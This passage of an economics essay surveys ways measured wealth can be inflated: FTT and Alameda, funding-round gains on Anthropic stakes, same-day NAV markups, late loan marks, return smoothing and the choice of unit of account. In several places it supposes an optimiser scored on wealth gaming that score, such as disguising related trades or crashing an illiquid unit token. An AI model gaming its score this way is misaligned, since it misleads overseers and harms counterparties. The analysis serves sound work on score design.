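The crypto exchange FTX issued its own token, FTT, which gave holders discounts on trading fees. Sam Bankman-Fried owned most of FTX and 90 per cent of Alameda, a trading firm. The following account comes mainly from the SEC's *Complaint* (2022) against Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Gary Wang, FTX's technology chief. Ellison pleaded guilty to criminal charges (Fortune, 2022).

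FTX created 350 million FTT tokens in 2019. It sold about 73 million to early buyers for some $10 million, or 14 cents each on average, and gave at least 175 million to Alameda. Alameda and FTX held most of the supply, and only a small part was in circulation. When early buyers were about to sell in 2019, and again when an outsider sold heavily in 2021, Bankman-Fried told Ellison to have Alameda buy FTT to support the price, which it did using its trading programs.

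Alameda bought from real sellers, but it was an affiliate of the issuer and already had a huge holding, so each purchase worked like the ten shares in the third ledger. At $22 a token, the 175 million free tokens came to $3.85 billion. Alameda used FTT as collateral to borrow billions of dollars from outside lenders and from FTX, which was lending it customers' money.

Nansen's *Blockchain Analysis* found that Alameda sent about 163 million FTT, then worth some $4 billion, to FTX in June 2022, possibly as security for a loan. That was nearly half of all FTT ever created, and Alameda could not have sold it for close to $4 billion. Bankman-Fried showed that he understood this problem the day after the Mango Markets scheme, when he publicly explained the difference between a "current price" and a "fair price" and said that FTX demanded more collateral for large, illiquid positions. But FTX had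 exempted Alameda from its automatic liquidation rules since 2020.

A leaked Alameda balance sheet listed $5.8 billion of FTT among $14.6 billion of assets, according to The Block's *Binance to sell FTX token holdings, Alameda CEO says leaked balance sheet is incomplete* (2022). Binance, a rival exchange, then announced it would sell its FTT, worth over $500 million. Ellison offered to buy all of it at $22 a token, although Alameda would have had to borrow the money. Two days later FTX stopped withdrawals, and FTT fell by about 80 per cent.

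### Gains from funding rounds

Large technology companies now lawfully book far bigger gains when AI companies raise money at higher prices. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. For the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported net income of $30.3 billion, including a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes the filing, which attributes $12.3 billion of the gain to "observable changes in price". The rest came from converting loans into shares.

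The next quarter's gain was larger. According to Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026), the company made $27.5 billion from operations and $53.4 billion before tax from other sources, primarily Anthropic. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns a stake in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) calculated that about $28.7 billion of Alphabet's $62.6 billion first-quarter profit came from revaluing stakes in private companies, mainly Anthropic.

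Critics point out that these gains bring in no cash, and that the investors and Anthropic are also each other's customers and suppliers. They worry about *circular investment*, in which some of the money that Amazon invests can return to it as sales when Anthropic buys its computing power. This differs from the CMS trades because Amazon has to deliver real computing power, which costs money to provide. Even so, it can make a supplier willing to overpay for shares.

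Suppose a supplier pays $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion, and the AI company spends the $10 billion on computing that costs the supplier $6 billion to provide. The supplier has its cash back, has spent $6 billion and owns shares worth $8 billion, so it is $2 billion ahead. An outside investor who paid the same price would lose $2 billion. The supplier's purchase therefore doesn't show that the shares are worth $10 billion, unless it would have made the same sales anyway. If the supplier already owned a large stake, it could also book a gain on that stake.

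Amazon has a strong defence. It told Fortune that Anthropic's Series G funding round triggered the first-quarter increase and that its investment was separate from its commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Singaporean state fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led that round, and neither sells computing power to Anthropic. Microsoft and Nvidia, which do, also took part. Amazon also had little choice about recording the gain, because accounting rules require it to update the value when a financing sets a new price, as The Next Web's *Amazon's best quarter in years was half-built on a $16.8 billion paper gain from Anthropic* explains.

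Unlike CMS, Amazon reported the amount openly and kept it out of operating income, which S&P Global (2026) considers the cleaner measure of how the business did in the second quarter. That quarter is harder to judge because Amazon also bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026). If Amazon paid the new price, it helped set the price used to value its older shares. But one interested buyer among many doesn't make a price false, and nothing here suggests that Amazon overpaid to raise the reported value of those shares.

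### An independent buyer with money at risk

A price is evidence of value when an independent buyer pays it with its own money and will lose that money if the price is too high. A buyer fails this test if it is the seller under another name, gets the money back through a side deal, or owns a large stake that the purchase will revalue. MAY176, CMS's trading partners and Alameda fail the test, while GIC and Coatue appear to pass it.

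The amount at risk also matters. The woman who bought Max Fosh's share was independent and used her own money, but with only £50 at stake she had little reason to investigate the company. An investor about to spend a billion dollars has much more reason to investigate it.

Applying this test in a wealth score requires knowing who owns each account and what else the parties have agreed. Researchers who had data on every Polymarket trade could still only estimate which accounts belonged together. An optimiser that can open new accounts, or find a partner with the same incentive, will try to make its trades look independent.

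Real buyers can also rely on a false price without knowing it. Someone who pays $9 for a token because it last traded at $10 is independent and risks real money, so the $9 price passes the test even if the $10 trade was between two accounts with the same owner.

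## Marking up assets that rarely trade

Many assets go for years without trading, including loans to small companies, stakes in private firms and shares of other funds. Their owners still need prices for their accounts, so someone has to estimate them, often an employee of the manager whose fees depend on the estimate.

### How a model produces a mark

American investment funds report their holdings at *fair value*. SBAI's *Private Market Valuations* (2025) defines this in the usual way, as the price a seller would receive in an orderly transaction between market participants on the date of the accounts. The American accounting standard, ASC 820, ranks the evidence for that price in three levels. Level 1 is a quoted price for the identical asset in an active market, such as the price of the saver's 200 listed shares. Level 2 covers other market evidence, such as the price of a similar bond.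 Level 3 relies on inputs nobody can observe in a market, such as a forecast of a private company's profits.

The board of a registered fund is legally responsible for determining fair value in good faith. It may pass the work to a "valuation designee", often the fund's own investment adviser, according to *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda at the SIFMA’s Private Markets Valuation Roundtable*.

Suppose a fund owns all the shares of a private company that makes kitchen units. The company earns $10 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation, and owes $60 million. If similar listed companies sell for ten times their earnings, the company is worth $100 million. Subtracting the debt leaves $40 million for the fund's shares.

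A valuer can also start from the cash that the company is expected to produce. If it will produce C next year, that amount grows at a rate g for ever, and investors require a yearly return of r, then

Value of the company = C/(r − g)

With C at $8 million, g at 2 per cent and r at 10 per cent, the company is again worth $100 million. The table shows what happens when the valuer changes one assumption.

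| Assumption | Company ($m) | Fund's shares ($m) | Change in the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate 10%, or multiple of 10 | 100 | 40 | – |
| Discount rate 9% | 114.3 | 54.3 | +36% |
| Discount rate 11% | 88.9 | 28.9 | −28% |
| Multiple of 11 | 110 | 50 | +25% |
| Multiple of 9 | 90 | 30 | −25% |

The debt stays at $60 million in every row, so the whole change falls on the shares. Two honest valuers could easily disagree about r by a percentage point, and a manager who prefers 9 per cent can use it without misstating any fact about the company.

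Accounting rules restrict this freedom when the fund first buys. If the fund paid a fair price of $40 million, its model must also give $40 million on that day, which fixes r at 10 per cent here. Accountants call this calibration, and Mondaq's *SEC Staff Statement On Fair Value Measurement And Disclosure Considerations* compares it to setting a scale to zero before weighing something. Later changes in the mark should come from changes that a buyer would also consider, but the manager is usually the first to judge whether anything has changed.

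### A gain on the day of purchase

A fund that buys a stake in another fund can avoid calibration. American accounting rules let it use the net asset value (NAV) that the other fund's manager reports, as a "practical expedient". According to Mondaq, the stake must have no readily determinable fair value, and the other fund must be an investment company that calculates its NAV by the standard rules for the date on which the buyer values the stake. The buyer can't use the expedient if it will probably sell the stake at a price other than NAV.

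Investors who want to leave a private fund early often have to accept less than net asset value (NAV). If an investor sells a stake with a NAV of $100 million for $80 million, the buyer can record the stake at $100 million the same day and report a gain of 25 per cent.

StepStone, an American investment manager, runs funds that do this. Jonathan Weil of the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, found that StepStone Private Markets bought 34 investments for about $164 million on 31 December 2025 and recorded a 15 per cent gain on them the same day. The gain was roughly $25 million. The largest gain in dollars was on a stake in Odyssey Investment Partners Fund VI, which StepStone marked up by 34 per cent.

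Two years earlier, another StepStone fund had paid $538,100 for a stake in a venture capital fund, CNK Fund IV, and marked it at $8.7 million the same day, about 16 times the price. That StepStone fund reported $424.4 million of net unrealised gains for the six months to 30 September. It accrued $60.7 million in incentive fees in that period, while its net realised gains were $1.4 million. Weil doesn't say how much of the unrealised gain, and therefore of the fees, came from same-day markups.

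An article in the National Law Review defends the practice, which critics call "NAV squeezing". It argues that the accounting rules permit these marks. It also argues that they are often the best available, because a fund that buys a small stake seldom sees enough of the other manager's portfolio to dispute the valuation. The buyer may also have found a bargain. If the seller needed cash quickly and the buyer can wait until the other fund sells its companies, the buyer may eventually collect the full $100 million.

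This defence is reasonable for a discount of 15 or 20 per cent, but it justifies a gain earned over several years of waiting, and the rule lets the fund report the whole gain on the first day. The buyer might also need cash one day and have to sell at a discount too. The defence is much weaker for the CNK stake, which was bought for $538,100 and marked at a NAV of $8.7 million. If that mark was right, the seller accepted about 6 per cent of what the stake was worth. That could happen, but such a low price gave the buyer good reason to doubt the NAV.

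A fund with $1 billion of assets that spends $50 million on stakes at a 20 per cent discount reports a same-day gain of 1.25 per cent. To report the same gain next quarter, it must buy more discounted stakes, perhaps with money from new investors attracted by its returns. Those investors overpay if the earlier markups were too high.

SEC staff addressed the expedient in a statement on 28 September 2026, signed by the agency's chief accountant and the head of its investment management division. They warned that a reported NAV may differ from what a sale would bring, and told funds to consider all reasonably available information about whether the other manager had calculated it properly. That includes prices from the growing secondary market, where investors sell fund stakes to one another. According to National Law Review's *Mark My Words*, the message is that NAV is an "expedient" and not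 a safe harbour. But the staff did not forbid same-day markups.

### From full value to zero in three months

A manager can also keep a mark high by leaving it unchanged. BlackRock TCP Capital is a listed fund that lends to medium-sized companies. It had lent about $25 million to Infinite Commerce Holdings, which buys and runs small businesses that sell through Amazon. The fund valued this loan at par, meaning the full amount owed, at the end of September 2025 and at zero at the end of December, according to InvestmentNews' *BlackRock's previously disclosed loan writedown adds to private credit jitters* (2026).

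A similar collapse had already happened that autumn. BlackRock held most of the roughly $150 million of private debt owed by Renovo Home Partners, a home improvement company that had abruptly filed for bankruptcy. BlackRock cut its valuation of the debt from 100 cents on the dollar to zero within about a month, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock Eyes 100% Loss on Private Loan Amid Debate Over Marks* (2025).

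A loan can lose its value suddenly, for example when a borrower's bank withdraws support. Huanqiu's *贝莱德一笔私人贷款三个月内估值归零 私募信贷估值滞后问题引担忧* reports that Victory Park, another lender to Infinite Commerce, also wrote off its whole position on 31 December, blaming weak demand and the effect of tariffs on inventory costs. That supports the zero valuation in December but doesn't explain the full value in September, when a buyer would surely have asked for some discount on a loan so close to worthless. The marks were probably late, but that doesn't prove anyone at BlackRock knew the loan was bad.

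The two loans were part of a longer decline. BlackRock TCP's NAV was $8.71 a share at the end of September 2025, and in January the fund said it would fall by about 19 per cent. The manager waived a third of its fee for the quarter, according to The Business Times' *BlackRock cuts value of private debt fund by 19%, waives fee*. By the end of September 2026, the NAV was $5.61. It fell by $0.97 in that last quarter, after further markdowns and the sale of $524 million of investments to a *continuation vehicle*, according to Benzinga's *BlackRock TCP Cap Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

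A continuation vehicle is a new fund that buys assets from an older fund, usually one with the same manager. It lets existing investors cash out without a sale to a competitor, but the manager is on both sides of the deal. The manager of an overvalued asset could use one to avoid an outside sale that would reveal the true price. BlackRock TCP's sale contributed to a lower NAV, so it didn't preserve the old marks. Managers say they typically obtain an outside opinion on the price.

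### What investigators have alleged and found

Noto (2026) reported in *BlackRock's CEO Exit Signals Private Credit Shift* that a federal investigation into valuations at BlackRock's private credit business was still open in July 2026, when its chief executive, Phil Tseng, was leaving. No regulator appears to have found that BlackRock TCP mismarked its loans.

Reuters reported in June that SEC enforcement staff were examining several continuation vehicles, including how managers valued the assets in them. Its three sources were anonymous, and it could not identify the funds. Reuters also noted that SEC scrutiny is not evidence of wrongdoing. Jay Clayton, when he was US Attorney in Manhattan, said prosecutors were interested because a manager that moves an asset between its own funds and sets the price itself is highly likely to "pick a price that benefits the house over investors".

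Investors have also sued Blue Owl, another large private credit manager. Two stockholders allege that its adviser inflated the values of technology loans and so collected $276 million in fees (Romero, 2026, *Investors sue Blue Owl advisor, allege inflated marks drove windfall fees*). A class action alleges that a Blue Owl fund misrepresented the value of its loans to software companies when it merged with another fund (Romero, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses Blue Owl of inflating assets in $4.3B merger*).

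The SEC did make findings in a smaller case in February 2026. In early 2020, an adviser had sold loans made by its parent company to its own private funds at close to full value, without checking whether the Covid shock had reduced their worth. Akin's *SEC Charges Credit Fund Adviser Over Principal Transaction Pricing Practices* (2026) explains that the SEC charged negligence, which doesn't require intent to deceive. According to Mondaq's *SEC enforcement action acts as valuation processes reminder for credit funds*, the adviser paid a $900,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and had already reimbursed the funds about $5 million.

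Regulators often avoid having to prove that a valuation was wrong. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Statement Highlights Valuation And Disclosure Expectations For Private Credit* (2026), SEC fraud orders about valuation have often rested on an adviser's failure to follow the method it had described to investors. The SEC staff's September statement takes a similar approach and creates no new duties. It reminded managers that they must estimate fair value even when a borrower hasn't provided all the information, asked for specific disclosure of the inputs behind Level 3 marks, and told auditors to be sceptical because such estimates are susceptible to "management bias". A manager who has disclosed a 9 per cent discount rate and can document the reasons for it should have little to fear, even if most buyers would have used 10 per cent.

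### Outside appraisers and Infinity Q

The best evidence in the managers' favour is a December 2025 study by Young Soo Jang and Ginha Kim, which Swedroe describes in *Understanding Valuation Discipline in Private Credit*. Jang and Kim compared a valuation firm's confidential appraisals with the marks that lending funds later published. Most of these funds were business development companies, as BlackRock TCP is. Only 4 per cent of the published marks were above the appraiser's recommended range, and only 1.4 per cent were above it by more than a percentage point. In the Covid crisis, nearly 5 per cent of loans were marked more than five points above their recommended values. Jang and Kim attribute this mainly to lenders knowing things about their borrowers that they couldn't easily document for an appraiser.

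About three quarters of business development companies used outside appraisers in 2022, often because their lenders required it. Fewer than 10 per cent of private equity funds did. The study is therefore reassuring about loans but provides little evidence about company stakes, whose marks have far more room to rise. Its data also come from a single appraisal firm. An appraiser who depends on the manager for information about a borrower can notice trouble just as late as the manager does.

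A manager can also corrupt an outside valuation by changing what goes into it. James Velissaris, founder of the New York firm Infinity Q, managed a mutual fund and a hedge fund that held complicated derivatives, many with payouts that depended on how much share prices moved. He told investors that a Bloomberg pricing service valued the derivatives independently, but he entered false terms for some of the contracts and altered the code the service used to price them. The SEC said in 2022 that he had overvalued the funds' assets by more than $1 billion while collecting tens of millions of dollars in fees.

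The mutual fund stopped redemptions in February 2021. Velissaris pleaded guilty to securities fraud in November 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison the following April. Prosecutors could prove his fraud because an investigator could compare the terms he had entered with those written in the contracts, but there is no written discount rate to check the kitchen company's valuation against.

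### Patterns in reported returns

Researchers who can't check individual marks can look for statistical traces of manipulation across many funds. Nicolas Bollen and Veronika Pool did this for hedge funds in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?* (2009). They pooled the monthly returns that funds reported to a database from 1994 to 2005 and counted how many fell into each narrow band. Without manipulation, they expected the counts to change smoothly from one band to the next, but they found too few small losses and too many small gains, as if managers had rounded slightly bad months up to slightly good ones. They estimated that about 10 per cent of the returns in the database were distorted.

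The gap disappeared in the three months before an audit and was absent in funds that held easily traded assets. Both results suggest that managers were temporarily overstating the value of their assets.

Philippe Jorion and Christopher Schwarz offered a more innocent explanation in 2014. Hedge funds report returns after fees, and an incentive fee applies only to gains. With a fee of 20 per cent, gains between 0 and 1 per cent shrink to between 0 and 0.8 per cent, while losses stay the same size. The same number of months falls within a narrower band, so small gains are packed 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as densely, and the distribution jumps at zero even if every manager is honest. This probably accounts for some of the gap, which makes the 10 per cent estimate doubtful. It doesn't obviously explain why the gap was missing from funds with easily traded assets, since they charge incentive fees too.

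Private equity managers have a particular reason to want high valuations when they are raising their next fund. In *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?* (2019), Gregory Brown, Oleg Gredil and Steven Kaplan used a large set of buyout and venture capital funds to test whether reported returns were unusually high during fundraising and whether the valuations held up afterwards. Some managers with poor results appeared to inflate their returns during fundraising. But they were less likely to raise another fund, so the large institutions that invest in these funds seem to have seen through the inflation on average. The best managers probably understated their valuations, perhaps because they didn't need the extra return and wanted to avoid disappointing investors later.

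These institutions can interview a manager for months before committing money, and can decline to invest. An individual who buys into one of the newer funds open to the public at its stated NAV has much less chance to investigate. So the evidence that professionals aren't fooled doesn't necessarily apply to the people buying StepStone's funds.

In venture capital, the headline valuation can be too high even when an independent investor has just paid a fair price for its shares, because new investors often receive better terms than existing shareholders. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a tenth of a start-up, on condition that it gets the first $100 million of any payout, or a tenth of the total if that is more. Newspapers report a valuation of $1 billion. If the company is equally likely to end up worth $1.4 billion or $60 million, the investor will receive $140 million or $60 million,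 an average of $100 million, so the price was fair. But the whole company is worth only $730 million on average, so the other nine tenths are worth $630 million rather than $900 million.

Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev applied a more realistic version of this calculation to 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion, in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They used the share terms in legal filings to model the value of each class of shares. Reported valuations were on average 48 per cent above their estimate of fair value, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100 per cent. At the estimated fair values, 65 of the 135 would have been worth less than $1 billion. Like other Level 3 valuations, these estimates depend on assumptions, here about how risky the companies were and when investors would sell. It is much more certain that the reported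 valuations were too high, because a share with extra protection can't be worth less than one without it.

Marking older, unprotected shares at the newest price therefore overstates W, even when no wash trade or friendly buyer is involved. Companies that book gains after funding rounds can make this error if they ignore the differences in terms between the older and newer shares.

### Do smooth marks show long-term value?

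Private funds usually report much steadier returns than the stock market. Their defenders say that listed prices swing with investors' mood, while an appraiser can ignore a panic and estimate what a company will earn over the next decade. This argument has some merit, because share prices do seem to move more than later dividends justify, and an owner who won't sell for ten years loses little if the price falls for a month.

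But fair value is an estimate of what a sale would bring on the day of the accounts, panic included. And in practice, many private marks follow the market late. Mila Getmansky, Andrew Lo and Igor Makarov described this in 2004 with a simple model, in which the return a fund reports is a weighted average of its recent true returns:

Reported returnₜ = θ₀Rₜ + θ₁Rₜ₋₁ + … + θₖRₜ₋ₖ

Each R is the true return in one period, and the weights θ add up to 1. Suppose each of the four weights is 0.25 and the assets lose 20 per cent in one quarter. Ignoring compounding, the fund reports a loss of 5 per cent in each of four quarters. An investor whose stake was worth $100 before the loss and who leaves after the first quarter receives $95 for a stake now worth $80, at the expense of those who stay.

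A mark really unaffected by the panic would have fallen only as far as the company's prospects had worsened, if at all. It would change only when there was news, so nobody could predict the next change from last quarter's market. Under smoothing, anyone who knows about the first loss of 5 per cent can predict the next three losses.

Smoothing doesn't raise the average return, because the weights add up to 1, so an optimiser scored on its wealth over many years would gain little from it. It would gain more if it could choose which quarter's marks count, or if its score also rewarded low risk. If the four weights are equal and true returns are independent from quarter to quarter, reported volatility is half the true figure. A fund that earns 8 per cent a year above the interest rate with a true volatility of 16 per cent would then report a return-to-risk ratio of 1 instead of 0.5.

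## Choosing or moving the unit of account

The methods so far raise the valuations of things the agent owns. But W is also measured in a unit, and an agent that can move prices can raise W by choosing a favourable unit or by making the unit cheaper. For such an agent, the instruction "maximise wealth" is incomplete unless it specifies the unit.

The choice of unit doesn't affect how a price-taker ranks portfolios by value. If one portfolio is worth more than another in pounds, it is also worth more in dollars, gold or loaves of bread, because the conversion divides both totals by the same number. An agent that moves prices may also change that number, so the same action can make it richer in one unit and poorer in another.

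### One monopolist with two best prices

Suppose an agent is the only producer of honey, and each litre costs 2 kilos of wheat to make. If the agent charges P kilos of wheat per litre, people buy 10 − P litres.

Profit in wheat = (P − 2)(10 − P)

The best price is 6. The agent sells 4 litres, gains 4 kilos on each and makes 16 kilos of wheat. To count the same profit in honey, divide it by the price of honey:

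Profit in honey = (P − 2)(10 − P)/P = 12 − P − 20/P

This is largest when P² = 20, so the best price is now about 4.47.

| Price | Litres sold | Profit in kilos of wheat | Profit in litres of honey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 3.00 |
| 4.47 | 5.53 | 13.67 | 3.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 2.67 |
| 7 | 3 | 15 | 2.14 |

Both calculations are correct. An owner who wants to spend the profit on wheat should charge 6, and one who wants honey should charge 4.47. Any price above 6 or below 4.47 is worse for both. Between those prices, a higher price lets the profit buy more wheat but less honey. An owner who counts in baskets of half a litre of honey and half a kilo of wheat should charge about 4.74, and every other price in that range is best for some other basket.

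Economists call this the price normalisation problem. Gabszewicz and Vial (1972), in *Oligopoly "A la cournot" in a general equilibrium analysis*, encountered it when they added large firms to a model of a whole economy. These models determine only relative prices, such as how much wheat a litre of honey fetches. The modeller has to add a rule to turn them into absolute prices, for example setting the price of wheat to 1. Dierker and Grodal (1999), in *The price normalization problem in imperfect competition*, point out that changing the rule changes what the firms are trying to maximise, even though the rule has no economic content and so shouldn't affect their objective.

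Most studies of single industries avoid the problem by assuming that a firm's owners neither own nor consume what it sells, as Dierker, Dierker and Grodal (2000) explain in *Objectives of an Imperfectly Competitive Firm*. In the honey example, that means the owners eat only wheat. Counting in pounds or dollars wouldn't solve the problem either, because people still have to spend the money on something, and the agent may have changed the prices.

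### How much the unit matters

Victor Ginsburgh's *In the Cournot-Walras general equilibrium model, there may be 'more to gain'* (1994) gives a numerical example with two goods in which changing the unit of account (the numeraire) does more good than removing the market's imperfections.

*Cournot-Nash Competition in a General Equilibrium Model of International Trade* (Dierker, Dierker and Grodal, 2003) gives a later example with a similar result. In each of two identical countries, a single firm makes one good and many competing firms make another. With perfect competition, a unit of the monopolised good would cost one unit of the other. The table shows what the monopolist charges when the countries don't trade.

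| Unit in which the monopolist counts profit | Price of its good |
|---|---|
| The competitive good | 2.12 |
| A basket with one tenth of its own good | 1.84 |
| A basket with half of its own good | 1.36 |
| Its own good | 1.00 |

If the two countries open their borders and the firms keep counting in the competitive good, competition between the two monopolists lowers the price to 1.44. Switching to the half-and-half basket lowers it below 1.44 without any trade. Even switching from the competitive good to the basket with one tenth makes everyone better off, including the shareholders, because they consume the monopolised good too. (The price of exactly 1 in the last row depends on the assumption that the firm ignores its own effect on wages and the cost of capital.) In another example, where the countries have different amounts of capital and labour, the choice of unit determines which country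 exports the monopolised good.

Dierker and colleagues ask why a baker with market power should count profits in butter rather than in slices of bread and butter. The question is fair if the bakery's owners eat bread, but the choice of unit may not matter much if bread is only a small part of their spending.

Willenbockel (2004), in *The Price Normalisation Problem in General Equilibrium Models with Oligopoly Power*, makes this reply with numbers. He compares a monopolist that ignores its effect on the rest of the economy with one that takes that effect fully into account and serves its shareholders' interests as consumers. If the monopolist receives about 3 per cent of consumer spending, the prices charged in the two cases differ by 1.5 per cent. The difference rises to about 9 per cent at 18 per cent of spending, and to about 30 per cent at 51 per cent. Willenbockel concludes that the error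 from ignoring the effect is negligible for firms of realistic size.

That is a good answer for an ordinary company scored in a major currency, but it is less reassuring for an optimiser that keeps growing. An agent can also be tiny compared with the economy but large compared with the market for its unit of account. For example, a trading program scored in a token that hardly trades may be able to halve the token's value in an afternoon.

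### Cheapening the unit

Suppose the honey producer has also saved 20 kilos of wheat, and its score is everything it owns, counted in honey:

Score in honey = (20 + profit in wheat)/P = 12 − P

The agent's score rises as it lowers the price. At a price of 6 kilos a litre, the agent has 36 kilos of wheat, which count as 6 litres. At a price of 2, it makes no profit, and its 20 kilos count as 10 litres. At a price of 1, it sells 9 litres at a loss of 1 kilo each and is left with 11 kilos, which count as 11 litres. At a price of half a kilo, it has only 5.75 kilos left, but its score is 11.5. As the price approaches zero, the score approaches 12, even though the agent has almost no wheat left.

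The agent could never obtain the 11.5 litres, because it is the only one selling honey at half a kilo of wheat a litre, and with 5.75 kilos it can make fewer than 3 litres. Selling honey this cheaply raises the score by giving the owner's wealth to customers, whereas most of the manipulations described earlier leave the owner no poorer.

An agent that doesn't produce the unit of account can lower its price by selling it. Suppose the trading program owns $1 million of shares and its score is measured in tokens worth $1 each. If it borrows tokens and sells them until the price falls to 50 cents, the measured value of its shares rises from 1 million tokens to 2 million. Its gain or loss on the token trades may be small compared with that increase.

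### Counting in a currency that is losing value

An agent that can choose its reporting currency can inflate its measured wealth without moving any prices. If a currency loses half its value every month, the measured value of an unchanged fortune doubles every month in that currency and is 4,096 times as large after a year.

Germany's inflation of the early 1920s is the classic case. Between January and October 1922, the price of a dollar rose from about 190 marks to more than 3,000. German share prices rose by far less, so shareholders' holdings were worth more in marks but bought less. Costantino Bresciani-Turroni, an economist who wrote a history of the inflation, gave the example of the carmaker Daimler. At one point the stock market valued the whole company at 980 million marks when one of its cars cost about 3 million, so Daimler was worth about as much as 327 of its cars.

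Adjusting for inflation would expose this if the price index is sound. But inflation also gives debtors a real gain. Someone who borrows 1,000 marks, buys goods with them and waits until prices have risen tenfold can pay off the loan, apart from interest, by selling a tenth of the goods. The debtor keeps the other nine tenths, but in a score kept in marks this gain looks the same as the increase recorded by everyone who owned goods.

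### Siegel's paradox

The unit can also create expected gains out of uncertainty. Suppose £1 buys $1 today, and next year it will buy either $2 or 50 cents, with equal chance. An American who counts in dollars swaps $100 for £100 with a British trader who counts in pounds. The American expects

½ × $200 + ½ × $50 = $125

The British trader now holds $100, which will be worth either £50 or £200, and so expects £125. The exchange rate starts at 1, but its expected value is 1.25 both in pounds per dollar and in dollars per pound. The economist Jeremy Siegel described this paradox in 1972.

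Both traders expect to gain 25 per cent from the same swap, although nobody has produced anything and one trader always gains exactly what the other loses. If the pound rises to $2, the American gains $100, which is worth £50, and the British trader loses £50. Each trader counts in their own currency, which is worth less when they win than when they lose, so their winnings are a larger number than their losses.

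Whether the gain is real depends on what the traders buy. If dollar prices stay the same regardless of the exchange rate, an American who shops at home can buy 25 per cent more on average. If the pound rises to $2 only because American prices have doubled, and falls to 50 cents only because they have halved, the American can buy the same amount as before in either case.

An optimiser that maximises its expected score doesn't make this distinction. Two programs scored in different currencies would both accept the swap and take on risk by doing so. Scoring them on the logarithm of wealth would fix this, because the logarithms of 2 and ½ cancel and the expected gain is zero in either currency. More generally, changing the unit subtracts the same amount from a price-taker's logarithmic score whatever it does, so its choices stay the same. Logarithms don't help with the honey producer, because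 it can change the amount subtracted. The logarithm of its profit in honey is still highest at 4.47.

### Cornering the money itself

In seventeenth-century New York, wampum, beads made from clamshells, served as money. The Native Americans who supplied the colony's furs wanted it rather than gold or silver, and the settlers also used it for everyday purchases. According to American Heritage's *The Corners of Wall and Broad*, a stuiver, a small Dutch coin, was worth six white beads in 1650 and sixteen by 1659. Frederick Philipse, a trader, then began buying up wampum and burying it in barrels. By 1666 a stuiver was worth three beads.

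American Heritage doesn't say how many beads Philipse buried or how much he made, and other causes may have contributed to the change. To illustrate the effect on his measured wealth, suppose he had buried 48,000 white beads and owned other property worth 3,000 stuivers.

| | At 16 beads to the stuiver | At 3 beads to the stuiver |
|---|---|---|
| Buried beads, in stuivers | 3,000 | 16,000 |
| Other property, in stuivers | 3,000 | 3,000 |
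| Total in stuivers | 6,000 | 19,000 |
| Total in beads | 96,000 | 57,000 |

His wealth more than triples in stuivers but falls by about 40 per cent in beads. It falls in beads because his other property is now worth 9,000 beads instead of 48,000, while the buried beads still count as 48,000.

At the new rate, Philipse could buy far more with each bead he dug up, at the expense of people who needed wampum to trade. A score in stuivers at least rises when he gains, although, as with other corners, he could not have spent the whole hoard without lowering the price again. An optimiser scored in beads would never have tried this corner. It would have done better to make wampum from clamshells as fast as it could, which would have given it more beads and raised the value of its other property in beads.

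### Counting in what the owners buy

Dierker and Grodal's solution is to let the owners' own purchases determine the unit. They call the objective *shareholders' real wealth*. A price maximises it if, at every other price the firm could charge, the shareholders as a group would be unable to afford more than the bundle they buy now. In symbols, let D(P) be the bundle that they buy when the price is P, and W(P) their total wealth at that price, including their other income. A price P* maximises real wealth if there is no price P for which

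cost of D(P*) at price P < W(P)

If there were such a price, the shareholders could buy everything they buy at P* and have something left over. The definition uses only relative prices, so the result is the same whether the accounts are in wheat, honey or pounds.

For a small rise in price, the shareholders' profit changes by the marginal profit, and the cost of the honey that they already buy rises by the number of litres. At the best price, the two are equal:

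Marginal profit = shareholders' own purchases of the product

In the honey example, marginal profit is 12 − 2P. If the shareholders buy half the output, the condition becomes

12 − 2P = (10 − P)/2

and the best price is about 4.67. It's easy to check that this beats a price of 6. At 6, the shareholders make a profit of 16 kilos and spend 12 of them on 2 litres of honey, which leaves 4. At 4.67 the profit falls to 14.22 kilos, but the same 2 litres cost only 9.33, which leaves 4.89.

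If the shareholders buy no honey, the best price is 6, as in the first calculation. If they buy all of it, the condition is 12 − 2P = 10 − P and the best price is 2, the cost of production, because a firm that sells only to its owners can't make them richer by overcharging them. Dierker and colleagues write that shareholders want their firm "to exploit all other consumers but not themselves". The price of 2 is below the earlier 4.47 because the owners here spend other income on honey, while the earlier calculation counted only the profit.

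In *General Equilibrium Oligopoly and Ownership Structure*, Azar and Vives (2021) avoid the choice of unit in another way, by having each firm maximise an average of its shareholders' utilities, weighted by the number of shares each one holds. Using this average as a score would require knowing those utilities, whereas real wealth requires only a record of what the shareholders buy and an estimate of how their purchases would change with the price.

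Measuring wealth in real terms has its own difficulties, because the owners may want very different prices. Suppose two people each own half of the honey firm. One buys no honey, and the other buys half of the output. The first wants a price of 6. The second wants a price of 2, because they would pay a higher price on every litre they buy but receive only half of any extra profit. The rule gives a price of 4.67, which neither wants.

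There may also be no best price. Dierker and colleagues explain that one price can beat a second, the second can beat a third, and the third can beat the first. A concave profit curve, like the one for honey, guarantees at least one best price, but many profit curves aren't concave. Dierker and colleagues also construct a firm with two owners for which prices of about 12.94 and 500.48 both maximise real wealth. Whichever price the firm charges, the goods the owners would buy at the other price could be divided so that both were better off.

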